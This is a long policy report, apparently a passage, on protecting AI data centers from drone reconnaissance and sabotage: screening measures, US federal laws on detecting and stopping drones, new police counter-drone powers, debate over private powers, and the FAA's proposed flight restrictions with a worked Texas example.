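The third strike on Yandex hit a site in Vladimir, a city east of Moscow, according to DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia*.

#### Why a saboteur might look first

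A country with satellites and long-range drones can find a building this large without sending anyone to the site. Mike Chapple, an IT professor, told Chan that such facilities are hard to hide. Close observation is more useful to a small group or a hired saboteur, who may have to get past a guard and can damage only a few pieces of equipment.

An attacker could disrupt an AI data center by damaging its outdoor power equipment, without knowing anything about the AI models inside. Large electrical transformers can take a year or more to replace.

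The effect of an attack depends on how much spare capacity is available elsewhere. Chapple said Amazon generally sets up its services to survive the loss of one data center, but losing several in one zone could leave too little capacity. If a training run fills an entire AI campus, no other site may have room for it. Engineers regularly save copies of a model during training, though, which limits the lost work.

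An attacker who has to watch a site before striking gives guards a chance to notice. The Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team's *Awareness of Preoperational Surveillance Tactics Associated With Terrorism Offers Opportunities*, issued by US counterterrorism agencies and the FBI in February 2026, gives guidance on noticing such surveillance. Guards would not get that chance if the attacker planned the strike from satellite images.

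### Ways to deny a view

There is very little published evidence on what it costs to hide a data center's equipment or how well hiding it works. The costs below follow from how the equipment and the site operate, and an operator would need its own engineers to price them.

| Measure | What it can hide | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls and slatted screens | Equipment and guard posts, from the road | Construction; screens too close to cooling units restrict airflow | A drone can see over them |
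| Roofs and full enclosures | Type and arrangement of equipment, from above | Ventilation, fire protection and space for repairs | Cooling units must still release their heat outdoors |
| Enclosed loading areas | Crates, labels and the number of items delivered | Floor space; possible queues of trucks | Observers can still count trucks |
| Varied patrols and deliveries | Predictable gaps and times | Staff time and harder scheduling | Shift changes and main gates are hard to vary |
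| Site layout | Sensitive entrances and equipment, if they face inward | Low during design, very high afterwards | Little effect on the view from above |
| Confidential treatment of permit drawings | Interior plans and security details | Legal and staff time | Public records law may require disclosure |
| Blurring on public maps | The site, from casual viewers | Little, if the map company agrees | Other satellite images remain available |

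A wall that hides equipment from the road can leave it visible to a drone. Suppose a 20-foot wall stands 30 feet in front of a row of 15-foot cooling units on flat ground. Someone on the road can't see the units, but a drone 350 feet up and 1,000 feet outside the wall can see their top 5 feet. Because the drone doesn't have to fly over the campus, closing the airspace directly above the site wouldn't stop it from photographing them.

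Covering equipment helps against overhead cameras, but observers can usually still tell what the equipment is. In China, substations often stand inside plain rectangular buildings, but Epoch AI notes that the cables coming out are still visible. The Emirates is considering underground data centers, according to the Tom's Hardware article *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Building underground would hide and protect far more, but the data center would still have to release its heat at the surface.

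Blurring a site on a public map does not hide it from a government. In April 2026 an officer of Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened OpenAI's Stargate AI campus in Abu Dhabi in a video described by The Next Web (2026). The video opened with a blurred satellite view and switched to sharp night-vision footage, with the text "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." The video alone doesn't establish how Iran got the footage, but it shows that the Guard knew exactly which site it was threatening.

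For an existing campus, the sensible first steps are to keep deliveries out of sight and make patrols less predictable. If the campus already has a covered dock, neither step requires rebuilding. Designers of a new campus can also put loading areas and staff entrances on the side away from public roads. Hiding the cooling equipment should come much later, because it is expensive and the permits may already reveal the equipment's capacity.

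Operators paying for walls may do better to choose ones that can also withstand damage. Some Russian data centers have begun strengthening the defenses around their outdoor engineering equipment, according to *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026). An American operator faces a much smaller risk of attack from the air, but a solid barrier around a transformer also protects it from vehicles and rifle fire. Building one could support a later request for a drone flight restriction, since the FAA proposes to consider whether an applicant has already taken reasonable steps of its own.

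## Who may lawfully detect or stop a drone

In the United States, a private company can generally look for drones with cameras, microphones, radar and Remote ID receivers, but using equipment that reads a drone's control signals is legally risky. A company that stops a drone in flight, which US law calls mitigation, is likely committing a federal crime, even over its own land. Trained state and local police have been allowed to stop drones since December 2025, but very few officers have the training.

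### What each federal law forbids

The most useful overview is an advisory that the Department of Justice (2020) issued in August 2020 with the FAA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the radio regulator. It isn't binding, and its list of who may stop a drone is out of date because it includes only federal agencies. But the criminal laws it describes still apply to companies, because Congress did not exempt companies when it exempted the police.

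Several laws, rather than a single ban, govern private action against drones. Congress wrote them mainly for airliners, telephones and computers, and each covers a different way of interfering with a drone.

| Law | What it forbids | Example at a data center | Are certified police exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft sabotage (18 U.S.C. 32) | Damaging, destroying or disabling an aircraft | Shooting the drone | Yes |
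| Aircraft piracy (49 U.S.C. 46502) | Seizing or taking control of an aircraft with wrongful intent | Taking over the controls and landing it | Yes |
| Computer fraud (18 U.S.C. 1030) | Accessing or damaging a computer without authorization | Sending false commands to the drone's computer | Yes |
| Satellite interference (18 U.S.C. 1367) | Obstructing a satellite transmission | Jamming the drone's GPS signal | Yes |
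| Jammer ban (47 U.S.C. 302a) | Making, importing, selling or using a device that breaks FCC interference rules | Importing a jammer | The FCC has waived some of its rules for approved systems |
| Radio interference (47 U.S.C. 333) | Deliberately interfering with authorized radio communications | Switching the jammer on | Yes, according to an FCC ruling that the wireless industry disputes |
| Wiretap Act (18 U.S.C. 2510 and following) | Intercepting the content of electronic communications | Tapping the drone's video feed | Yes |
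| Pen-register law (18 U.S.C. 3121 to 3127) | Recording or decoding the data used to route or identify communications | Logging the controller's identifier | Yes |

Shooting down a drone can carry up to 20 years in prison. Aviation law treats a drone as an aircraft, so the aircraft sabotage law can apply to a $500 quadcopter as well as an airliner. Disabling a drone with a net gun or a laser is no safer legally than using a shotgun.

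Taking over the controls and landing the drone does less damage but may break more laws. The piracy law requires "wrongful intent", but the Department of Justice advised that intending to take control without legal authority could be enough. The computer fraud law may also apply, because the guard would be sending commands to the drone's onboard computer.

A jammer transmits noise that drowns out the link between the drone and its controller. Many consumer drones use the same frequencies as Wi-Fi, so a jammer can also disconnect laptops, wireless alarms and the neighbors' networks. The ban on interference protects the drone's own link too, because it covers unlicensed devices that follow FCC rules. Jamming GPS could also break the satellite law. If the jammer disrupted police or emergency radio, its user could face a further charge under 18 U.S.C. 1362, which protects communications used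 for military or civil defense.

The federal rule on police counter-drone work, whose text CustomsMobile (2026) reproduces, requires certification for catching a drone in midair but not for putting up a barrier that pilots have a duty to avoid, such as netting attached to a structure. The provision is about police, so it gives companies no guarantee. But a net over a transformer yard affects a drone only if the pilot flies into it, so it is the least legally risky way to physically keep a drone out.

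### Why some sensors carry less risk than others

The legality of a detection system depends on what it does with a drone's communications, not on labels such as "passive" or "detection only." The advisory recommends that buyers do their own legal and technical analysis instead of relying on the vendor's claims.

Cameras, thermal cameras and microphones pick up light, heat or sound from the drone, and radar picks up reflected radio waves. None of them has to capture the messages between the drone and its pilot, so the surveillance laws are unlikely to apply. The July 2026 rule supports this reading by listing the same sensors as examples of systems that police can use without relying on the special legal protection Congress gave them.

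According to the Department of Justice, a company using radar to detect drones needs a Radiolocation Service license from the FCC to transmit. The application must identify the locations and frequencies it wants to use. The company doesn't have to coordinate frequencies with other users beforehand, but near a federal facility it may want to talk to officials first, because the FCC will check for conflicts and can reject the application. The company may also have to give the FAA advance notice of a radar mast near an airport. The FAA has seen large differences between what vendors claim about their detection equipment and how it performs, including how much radio interference it causes.

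#### Receivers that read control signals

Radio receivers can be more useful than cameras because they may identify a drone's model and locate its pilot, even at night. They do this by picking up the communications between the drone and its controller, which two surveillance laws protect.

The Wiretap Act covers the content of communications, which would normally include a drone's video feed and might include some of the data that passes automatically between the drone and the controller. The pen-register law covers information that identifies or routes a communication, such as a device's serial number. Police can get a court order to collect such information in a criminal investigation, but a private company can't. The pen-register law's exceptions are mainly for communications providers.

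The Wiretap Act has two exceptions that could help, one for communications "readily accessible to the general public" and one for radio signals from an aeronautical communications system, which might include a drone's control link. But the advisory warns that case law leaves the scope of both uncertain. It cites *Joffe v. Google* (2013), in which a federal appeals court refused to treat data that Google's Street View cars had collected from unencrypted home Wi-Fi networks as readily accessible to the public. Even a good argument under the Wiretap Act might not be enough, since the pen-register law has no matching exception for public signals.

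A receiver that only measures the strength and direction of a signal should carry less legal risk than one that decodes the signal and stores an identifier. Many commercial products do both, so the risk depends as much on the settings as on the hardware. A company that intercepts signals unlawfully could be sued as well as prosecuted. Under another federal law, it can be a crime even to possess a device that is primarily useful for secretly intercepting communications.

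A Remote ID receiver is legally much safer than one that decodes the control link. It also picks up radio signals and records a serial number, and the pen-register law has no explicit exception for it. But the FAA designed Remote ID as a public broadcast, so prosecuting someone for receiving it would make little sense. The FAA's May 2026 proposal would require a site with a drone flight restriction to be able to receive Remote ID, either itself or through a contractor. However, a pilot with bad intentions can turn the broadcast off.

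Business groups want the government to settle the status of other radio receivers. Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the July rule's list of unrestricted sensors omits radio receivers and could discourage companies from using them. The list only gives examples, so the omission doesn't make radio detection illegal. But Crenshaw and Roberti have a good point that federal policies conflict. The FAA proposes to ask applicants for flight restrictions to describe two years of drone activity near their sites, which many companies would struggle to do without the equipment whose legality is in doubt.

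Police may also be unable to use control signals that a company intercepts unlawfully. The July rule forbids them to request, buy or rely on such data from anyone who had no legal authority to intercept it. Radar tracks, video and Remote ID logs avoid this problem.

Detecting a drone also doesn't show that its pilot did anything wrong. Most drone flights are legal, and the advisory cautions against acting against a drone before establishing whether its flight broke FAA rules.

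### Who has the power to stop a drone

#### Federal agencies

Four federal departments have powers to stop drones: Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security. The military's main counter-drone statute is 10 U.S.C. 130i, according to DroneLife. It covers particular military facilities and assets, so a commercial data center would not normally qualify. Even where the law allows commanders to stop drones, they may be unable to or choose not to, and they brought down none at Langley.

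The Justice and Homeland Security departments have had similar powers under 6 U.S.C. 124n since 2018, initially to protect "covered" facilities and assets. Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that Congress widened these powers in December 2025 to include actions necessary to enforce the law or protect the public. That could bring federal help to a private site in a serious case, but a company can't count on it, because the two departments acknowledged in the July rule that federal counter-drone resources are insufficient for the scope of the threat, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026).

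#### State and local police

The SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defense law signed on December 18, 2025, gave prison authorities and state, local, tribal and territorial police the power to stop drones that pose a credible threat. The police must first complete federal training and may use only types of equipment that federal agencies have approved. Their powers expire on December 31, 2031, unless Congress renews them. The Homeland Security Department's powers were to last until September 30, 2031, according to C-UAS Hub's *NDAA Expands C-UAS Authorities for State and Local Law Enforcement*.

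On July 1, 2026, the Justice and Homeland Security departments put the act into practice with an interim final rule, which took effect before they had considered public comments. It creates two certifications:

- **Detection and warning.** An officer takes a free online course and passes a test. The officer may then use equipment that would otherwise break the surveillance laws and may warn the pilot. The officer may also confiscate a drone that poses a credible threat, once it is no longer flying.
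- **Mitigation.** An officer also attends a two-week course at the FBI's counter-drone training center in Huntsville, Alabama, and can then jam, take over, disable or destroy drones with the types of equipment the course covered.

The act exempts certified police from the aircraft, computer, satellite and surveillance laws, but not from communications law, so the FCC acted separately on July 2. The FCC's *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026) authorizes police to transmit with approved counter-drone systems for 180 days, so the permission expires in late December 2026 unless the agency extends or replaces it. A companion ruling, summarized in the FCC's *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats*, concludes that police jamming under the act does not violate section 333. It gives the same protection to private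 parties working for the federal government or under its oversight, such as federal contractors. This does not cover a data center company defending its own site.

The wireless industry's trade association, CTIA, disputes the FCC's legal reasoning and filed four petitions in August 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). CTIA argues that Congress listed the laws from which police are exempt and left out section 333, so the FCC can't add it. CTIA's members have an obvious interest in avoiding interference with their networks, but the argument is serious. If a court agreed, police could still have the power to shoot down a drone or catch it in a net, but their power to jam one would be in doubt.

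On November 9, 2026, the Transportation, Defense, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice departments announced an agreement on evaluating and deploying counter-drone technology. The FAA will quickly assess the safety risks of proposed systems and can restrict the surrounding airspace to further protect aircraft, according to Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026). The agreement could help approved equipment reach federal teams sooner, but an agreement between departments can't exempt a private company from criminal law, and nothing in the announcement suggests that this one is meant to.

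### Whether police could stop a drone at a data center

Police could use these powers at a private data center, but only if they have trained officers and approved equipment, and only against a drone that poses a credible threat.

Whether the site qualifies is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The act covers critical infrastructure, and a senior official in the police agency decides whether a property qualifies. A large data center that supports banks or hospitals has a fairly good claim. A campus used only to train one company's AI models has a weaker one, since it is harder to argue that losing it would have a debilitating effect on the country. But the rule also covers threats to the safety or security of "people, a facility, or an asset", so police may not need to classify the data center as critical infrastructure.

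Before an operation, the police agency has to do the following:

1. Adopt a written policy, have a lawyer review it, and certify to the federal government that the policy is in place.
2. Assign a certified operator who also holds an FAA remote pilot certificate.
3. Notify federal agencies through an online portal, normally at least 30 days ahead.
4. Coordinate with the FAA and get the FCC's permission for any equipment that transmits.
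5. Complete and sign an operations plan that a lawyer has reviewed, and normally submit it at least 7 days ahead.

The Justice and Homeland Security departments don't approve or reject the plan. One plan can cover a permanent site, such as a data center, for up to 365 days.

An emergency exception applies when a drone poses an imminent risk to human life and there isn't time to coordinate. An agency that relies on it must send the required notifications within two hours. The agency still needs a certified officer and approved equipment, so the exception won't help if the nearest sheriff's department has neither. A threat only to transformers or cooling equipment might not qualify.

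#### What counts as a credible threat

The certified officer must have a reason to think that this particular drone poses a current risk. The officer can consider an unusual payload, evasive flying, a direct approach to sensitive equipment or a violation of FAA rules. Earlier flights over the site can add to the case but aren't enough on their own. If there is time, the officer should warn the pilot first. The response must not endanger the public more than the drone does. A supervisor can tell the officer to hold back, but can't order the officer to act against a drone that the officer doesn't consider a credible threat. The police must alert the FAA within five minutes of activating a mitigation system, or as soon as practicable, and submit a report within 48 hours.

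The case for stopping a drone that only takes pictures is much weaker. The rule treats reconnaissance as a sign of a threat only when the law protects the site from it, and the photography laws that protect military installations don't cover an ordinary data center. Police in Texas might have a better argument, because state law restricts drone surveillance of private property. The rule also forbids officers to count activity protected by the First Amendment as evidence of a threat, which could matter if the pilot is a journalist.

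The new police powers are more useful against sabotage than against reconnaissance. If a drone films a row of generators from 300 feet and leaves, police probably couldn't justify bringing it down without other signs of danger, even if a foreign government had secretly sent it. They would have a strong case if the drone were trailing a copper wire toward a substation, like the one found in Pennsylvania in 2020.

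A federal flight restriction wouldn't authorize anyone to stop a drone, but it could make the officers' decision easier, because flying in restricted airspace is one of the signs of a threat they may consider.

#### Whether anyone is available

The FBI's center had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by July 1, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies. Keeping one certified officer on duty at a site around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about four officers working 40 hours each, before allowing for vacations and illness. At that rate, all 61 officers could have covered about 14 sites. More officers have probably been trained since then, but prisons and large public events also need them.

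An agency without its own program can get help from a certified agency under a written agreement, so a company near a small department might also ask the state police for help. The company can't hire a contractor to run the equipment for the police, because the rule lets contractors maintain mitigation systems and assist with training, but not operate the systems or decide whether a drone is a threat. Contractors can run cameras, radar and other sensors that don't need the special exemption.

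Police can share a radar track or a camera image with the company that runs the site. But if they use their exemption to extract the pilot's location from the control signal, they generally can't give that location to the company just to keep it informed.

Asking for protection is still worthwhile, even if the police are likely to refuse. Twice a year, agencies using these powers must report how many requests they received from private owners of critical infrastructure, how many they couldn't meet and why. The FBI will use those figures to assess whether the police can protect such sites or the owners need powers of their own.

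### Attempts to give private operators more power

The Security Industry Association's *SIA Drone Security Subcommittee Applauds Inclusion of Key Counter-UAS Legislation* (2025) supports extending "the appropriate authorities" to trained security staff at critical infrastructure. The subcommittee's chair is a vice president at D-Fend Solutions, which sells counter-drone equipment and would benefit from a larger market.

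Congress has not gone that far. H.R. 5061, a 2025 House bill, covered drone detection and mitigation at critical infrastructure sites, but its pilot program for stopping drones was for law enforcement, according to Unmanned Airspace. A draft from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2025) defined "covered site" to include energy facilities, railroads, refineries and chemical plants. It didn't name data centers, although a court could have read "critical infrastructure" to include some of them. Congress instead passed the SAFER SKIES Act as part of the defense bill.

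The defense bill for fiscal 2027 seems unlikely to change this. *Drones and National Security* (Wakefield, Inman and colleagues, 2026) summarized the main drone provisions in the House and Senate committee versions as of July 1. Those provisions concern military purchasing, organization and cooperation with Ukraine and Israel, and none gives powers to private operators. The summary was selective, and members were still proposing amendments, so a company that depends on the answer would need to check the final text.

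States can't easily fill the gap. Louisiana and Wisconsin have pursued their own counter-drone measures, but such laws may conflict with the FAA's authority over airspace, according to Route Fifty's *Defense law includes expanded counter-drone authority* (2026). States also can't exempt anyone from federal criminal law.

The SAFER SKIES Act requires the Justice and Homeland Security departments to report to Congress by December 18, 2026, one year after the act became law. The report must cover how police have used the new powers and whether owners of critical infrastructure need them too. The departments may have little evidence about how well the police system works, because few officers are certified and police have only a few months of experience under the rule.

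### Should trained private guards be able to stop drones?

#### The case for private powers

Supporters can point out that only people already at the site have time to act. A drone flying at 40 miles an hour covers a mile in 90 seconds. Unless police are on site with their equipment running, they will arrive after the drone has left or hit something.

Private security officers at American nuclear plants already carry rifles and may use deadly force to protect the reactor. It seems odd that they could shoot an intruder but couldn't use approved software to land a drone. Congress could require guards to take the same two-week course that police take, limit them to approved equipment and make companies pay for any damage.

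The SAFER SKIES Act contains a partial precedent. Its definition of a correctional agency, quoted by the FCC, includes a private party that runs prisons under contract with a law enforcement agency, so Congress seems to have accepted that some company employees could use these powers. It isn't clear how this fits with the July rule's ban on contractors. Also, unlike a data center company, a company running a prison is doing a public job under government supervision.

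#### The case against them

Opponents' most basic concern is aviation safety. A disabled drone can fall on a person or a road, a guard could mistakenly aim a laser or projectile at a helicopter, and GPS jamming could affect aircraft well beyond the site. Supporters would reply that private operators could be limited to gentler methods, such as taking control of a drone, and barred from working near airports. Those limits would reduce the danger, but takeover software doesn't work on every drone.

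Radio interference is harder to contain because it doesn't stop at the property line. CTIA has asked the FCC to start with a closely monitored pilot program before even the police begin jamming drones. Opponents can reasonably ask why Congress should add thousands of private sites before anyone knows how well the police system works. An advance on-site test could show how far a jammer's signal reaches, but conditions change when a neighbor installs new equipment or an ambulance drives past.

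The US military has mistakenly brought down a Customs and Border Protection drone, and a private guard would know less than the military about which police, utility or delivery drones were nearby. Thousands of commercial, recreational and police drones fly in the United States on any given day, most of them legally, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026). Better Remote ID coverage and a shared list of authorized flights would help guards avoid mistakes, but neither would identify every drone.

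Giving companies these powers would also raise privacy problems. A system that reads control signals may collect data about every drone in range, including those just passing by. Congress could require companies to delete the data, as police generally must within 180 days, but someone would have to check that they did.

A company may also have its own reasons to want a drone gone. A guard with a jammer could have stopped Floodlight from filming the unpermitted generators in Vineland, then reported that the drone looked threatening. Police make mistakes and can be too friendly with a large local employer, but they don't work for the company being filmed. Heavy penalties and mandatory recordings would deter some abuse, but they wouldn't help much if the company controlled most of the evidence and the flight was already over.

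#### How much private powers would help

Private jammers would be least useful against the most capable attackers. Some drones receive commands through a thin optical fiber that unwinds behind them, so they have no radio link to jam. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told lawmakers in June 2026 that physical force was the only way to bring these drones down, according to IANS's *US seeks new powers to stop drone threats* (2026). A drone that follows a programmed route also doesn't need a continuous link to its pilot. Letting companies use guns or interceptor drones against either type would increase the danger to people nearby.

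Counter-drone powers for private operators would still help against a realistic threat, an attacker with an ordinary consumer drone. The case for them is therefore stronger at a chemical plant, where one small explosion could kill people, than at most data centers, where the most likely losses are computing time and expensive equipment. If Congress wants to experiment, a small pilot at a few high-risk sites, with police supervision and a ban on jamming, would make more sense than granting the powers to critical infrastructure operators in general.

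Congress could make it clearly legal for companies to use radio receivers that collect only a drone's identity, position and pilot location, with a limit on how long they keep the data. The receivers would help police find pilots without the risk of falling debris or jammed phones, but they would not bring drones down.

#### Rules in Europe

Britain's rules are similar to those in the United States. A 2021 law allows senior police officers and some other public officials to authorize interference with a drone to prevent certain offenses. A company that jams a drone's signal on its own initiative commits an offense under the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006.

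Reuters' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026) reports that some governments elsewhere in Europe have started to give infrastructure companies powers that used to be reserved for the military. Some utilities want permission to shoot down drones themselves, and officials fear attacks that could cut off power to millions of people. The rules vary widely, and in some places it is still unclear who may order a response. These countries are closer to the war in Ukraine and face a greater threat of sabotage, so their choices don't show that American data centers need the same powers. But their experience could give Congress evidence on whether companies can stop drones without causing more harm than they prevent.

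## Applying for a drone flight restriction over a data center

A private company is not allowed to stop a drone, but it may eventually be able to ask the FAA to bar many drones from flying over its site. In May 2026 the agency proposed a rule that would let operators of critical infrastructure request an unmanned aircraft flight restriction (UAFR), which it compares to a "virtual no trespassing sign". Pilots would know where they may not fly, and the authorities could penalize those who flew there anyway, but the restriction would not physically keep drones out.

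Nobody can apply yet. Under the proposed criteria, a cloud data center that banks and government agencies depend on would have a good chance of qualifying. A campus that only trains AI models probably wouldn't, unless it had a large power plant or substation of its own.

### Ten years from law to proposal

In section 2209 of a 2016 aviation law, Congress gave the FAA 180 days to set up a process for requests for drone flight restrictions. The law listed energy facilities, oil refineries, chemical plants and amusement parks, along with "other locations that warrant such a restriction". Congress added railroads in 2018. In 2024, it added state prisons and removed the catch-all category, so a data center has to qualify as critical infrastructure.

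The FAA missed that deadline and two later ones. In June 2025 the president ordered it to finish the rule as soon as practicable, and it published the proposal on May 6, 2026. Comments were originally due July 6, but an extension notice, FAA (2026), moved the deadline to August 5.

The agency doesn't appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. The 2024 law allows it 16 months from the proposal, or until September 2027. An operator can use the proposed criteria to prepare, but they could change before the rule is final.

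### Standard and special restrictions

A standard restriction would cover the airspace over the site, normally from the ground up to 400 feet. It would apply only to drones, and many commercial and government drones could still cross it. Their pilots would have to broadcast Remote ID, notify the site beforehand and cross in the shortest practicable time.

A special restriction would be much stricter. The FAA proposes it for places with a credible safety or security threat, mainly federal sites. Nobody could fly a drone there without permission from the federal agency responsible for the restriction, and anyone other than that agency would also need the FAA's approval. A private site could get a special restriction if the FAA or a security agency, such as the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Energy, sponsored it. The FAA's examples are sites that support defense production,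 intelligence operations or the continuity of government, and it expects to grant only a few. A data center that runs classified government systems might find a sponsor, but this would be much harder for a commercial operator with a few unexplained drone sightings.

The FAA is inconsistent about penalties. In one place it describes civil penalties for violating a standard restriction and civil or criminal penalties for violating a special one. But the text of the proposed rule allows criminal penalties for violating any restriction issued for national or homeland security, which could include a standard one. A data center operator that wants violators to face possible prosecution would therefore have reason to base its request on security as well as safety.

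### Which data centers would qualify

Every applicant would have to show six things:

1. The site is permanent and has defined boundaries.
2. It is critical infrastructure.
3. It meets the criteria for one of the sectors in the rule.
4. It has restricted access, designated security staff and monitoring that includes a Remote ID receiver.
5. At least one important part of it is vulnerable to drones.
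6. Damage or disruption there would have a debilitating effect on a region or the country.

The sector criteria most relevant to a data center campus are these:

| Sector | Type of facility | What it must show |
|---|---|---|
| Information technology | Data center that hosts cloud platforms, federal systems or data that several sectors rely on | Its loss could have a debilitating effect on national security, defense or critical government operations |
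| Information technology | Data center that supports interconnected services | Disruption could have a debilitating regional or national effect on several other sectors |
| Information technology and communications | Internet exchange point or colocation data center | Peak traffic of at least 1 terabit per second |
| Information technology | Exposed long-distance fiber cables at a data center | Their loss could have a debilitating effect on national security, defense or critical government operations |
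| Financial services | Site run by an outside service provider | It supports transaction processing, custody, authentication or cloud services |
| Energy | Power plant | Capacity of at least 500 megawatts |
| Energy | Substation | At least 500 kilovolts, or 345 kilovolts in the main Texas grid |

An internet exchange point is a place where networks connect to each other, and a colocation data center rents space to many customers. One terabit per second can carry about 200,000 video streams of 5 megabits per second each.

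None of these criteria mentions AI training. The first two information technology criteria depend on harm to someone other than the owner, which is hard to show for a campus that only trains models. A campus that also runs models for government agencies, or for services essential to several industries, has a much stronger case. So does one that rents out computing power, because the FAA's examples include companies that provide computing infrastructure as a service.

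The traffic threshold probably won't help a training site either. Chips in a large training cluster exchange far more than 1 terabit per second with each other, but most of that traffic never leaves the campus. The FAA cites a database of places where networks connect, which suggests that the threshold applies to traffic between networks.

The financial criterion looks the easiest to meet, since it has no minimum size and mentions cloud services. A cloud company that serves banks might apply under it, though it would still have to show a regional or national effect. An AI company that works for the Defense Department could apply under the criterion for military contractors. The FAA's examples for that criterion are aircraft, missiles, ships and similar equipment, but the list is open-ended. The FAA could also waive the eligibility requirements, or deny a request from a site that meets all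 of them.

### The application, step by step

The applicant would submit everything through an FAA web portal with protections for sensitive security information. The main steps are:

1. **Get everyone with a legal interest in the land to agree.** At a data center this could include a developer, a tenant and a utility with an easement. The FAA won't process the application until they have settled any disputes.
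2. **Draw the boundary and propose a ceiling.** The restriction can't extend past the property line, and the FAA intends to draw the smallest practicable shape. It can consist of several separate areas.
3. **Describe the security perimeter and the plan for responding to drones.** The perimeter can be a fence, but it can also consist of cameras, patrols or terrain that is hard to cross. The FAA is unlikely to approve a request from a site that has done nothing to limit public access.
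4. **Report drone traffic over the previous 24 months, if records are available.** The applicant gives the type of each operation, if known, and whether it knows the operator. It also counts the flights that had nothing to do with the site.
5. **Identify the vulnerability.** This means naming the equipment or procedures that a drone could exploit or accidentally disrupt. A row of outdoor transformers is a more convincing example than the campus as a whole.
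6. **Describe the consequences.** The applicant explains how an incident would affect the site's work and the safety or security of others. For a data center, this means saying which outside services would fail and for how long.
7. **Explain how the restriction would fit into the security plan.** The FAA wants to know how guards would notice a violation, whom they would call and how the company would train them.
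8. **Describe the effects on others.** If a hospital flies blood over the campus, the applicant should estimate the cost of a detour and look for ways to reduce it, such as a smaller boundary. It must also list nearby parks, historic sites, protected species and other environmental concerns.
9. **Wait for public comments.** If the FAA conditionally approves the request, it publishes the proposed restriction for at least 30 days of comment, except in limited cases, and then makes a final decision.

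After a denial, the operator has 30 days to fix the problems or ask the FAA to reconsider. A restriction lasts up to five years, and the operator should request a renewal at least 120 days before it expires. In the meantime, the operator must report drone flights to the FAA every year and most changes to its application within five business days.

A lack of drone records wouldn't automatically disqualify a site. The FAA says a site with very light drone traffic could still get a restriction because of an unusual vulnerability, while heavy traffic alone isn't enough. Records would still provide a baseline for judging later whether the restriction worked. A data center operator that expects to apply can start a log now with a Remote ID receiver and cameras, which would also meet part of the security requirement.

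The process seems poorly suited to protecting a campus during construction, when more of it is visible from a drone than at any later time. To get a year-round restriction, a site must normally have met its sector's criteria on more than 290 days of the previous calendar year, and a newly operating site has to supply other data. The operator of an unfinished power plant or data hall would struggle to show that anyone depends on it.

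Applying could also make a sensitive site easier to identify. The FAA would publish the restriction's boundaries in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and show them on a public website. This won't matter much for most large campuses, because their locations are already public. But a company that has kept quiet about which building handles government work might not want an official map that singles it out.

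### A worked example in Texas

The hypothetical campus in this example has a 600-megawatt gas plant with a 310-foot stack, a 345-kilovolt substation and several halls used only to train AI models. It is connected to the main Texas grid.

| Part of the campus | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plant | 600 megawatts against a minimum of 500 | Meets the energy criterion |
| Substation | 345 kilovolts against a minimum of 345 in the Texas grid | Meets the energy criterion exactly |
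| Training halls | Any of the data center criteria | Probably meets none |

The same substation would not qualify in Ohio, where the minimum is 500 kilovolts, or in El Paso, which is in Texas but not on the main Texas grid.

The usual ceiling is 400 feet. A higher one is possible if the tallest structure inside the boundary is more than 300 feet tall. In that case, the FAA adds 100 feet to the structure's height and rounds up to the next multiple of 50:

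310 + 100 = 410, which rounds up to 450 feet.

The 450-foot ceiling would apply across the whole restricted area, not just above the stack, because the FAA wants limits that pilots can easily remember. If the stack were 300 feet tall, or stood outside the boundary, the ceiling would be 400 feet.

Even if the plant or substation meets the energy criteria, the company must still show that losing it would have a debilitating regional or national effect. That would be hard if the plant supplied only the campus. If it also sold electricity to the grid, the case would be better but not overwhelming, since 600 megawatts is less than 1% of the Texas grid's peak demand of more than 85,000 megawatts. The company might have a stronger case for the substation if other customers' power also flows through it.

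Because the boundary has to fit the specific security concern, a request based on the power plant and substation might produce a restriction over only those two areas, leaving the training halls open to any drone. The company could argue that the whole campus is a single facility and that the equipment next to the halls is just as exposed. But each application covers only one facility, and the FAA doesn't explain whether a power plant and a data center on the same property count as one.

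### What a restriction would cost

The FAA estimates the total cost of the program at $21 million to $31 million a year, assuming that 9,159 sites apply over five years. Dividing by the number of sites gives:

- $21 million / 9,159 ≈ $2,300 per site per year
- $31 million / 9,159 ≈ $3,400 per site per year

These figures include the government's review costs, which the FAA puts at about $1,000 per application. They are slightly misleading for an individual site because the FAA assumes that equal numbers of sites apply each year, so the average site pays the annual costs for only three of the five years. A site that applied at the start would pay $5,000 to $10,000 for the application, $2,800 for a Remote ID receiver and $1,000 a year to run it. The total over five years is $12,800 to $17,800, or about $2,600 to $3,600 a year.

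The FAA's estimate of the cost of applying may well be too low. The agency has no data on what these applications cost, so it used the cost of requesting an exemption from its other rules. It also expects applicants to spend about 55,000 hours a year on paperwork for roughly 1,830 applications. That is only 30 hours each for two years of drone records, a response plan, an environmental list and an agreement among everyone with rights to the land. The FAA can also require an applicant to pay for an environmental study. But even ten times the estimated cost would be trivial for a campus that costs billions of dollars.

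Delay could be a bigger problem than money. The expected volume is about seven applications every working day. The FAA plans to decide each one within 90 days but expects to send many letters announcing delays. It estimates that about 125,000 facilities could be high priorities for a restriction, so the workload would grow quickly if more than the assumed 7% applied.

### What a restriction wouldn't prevent

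A restriction would stop at the property line, so a drone could still film from just outside it. On a large site, equipment near the middle would be harder to film in detail. The FAA has asked whether it should ever extend restrictions beyond the property line, but its current proposal would not.

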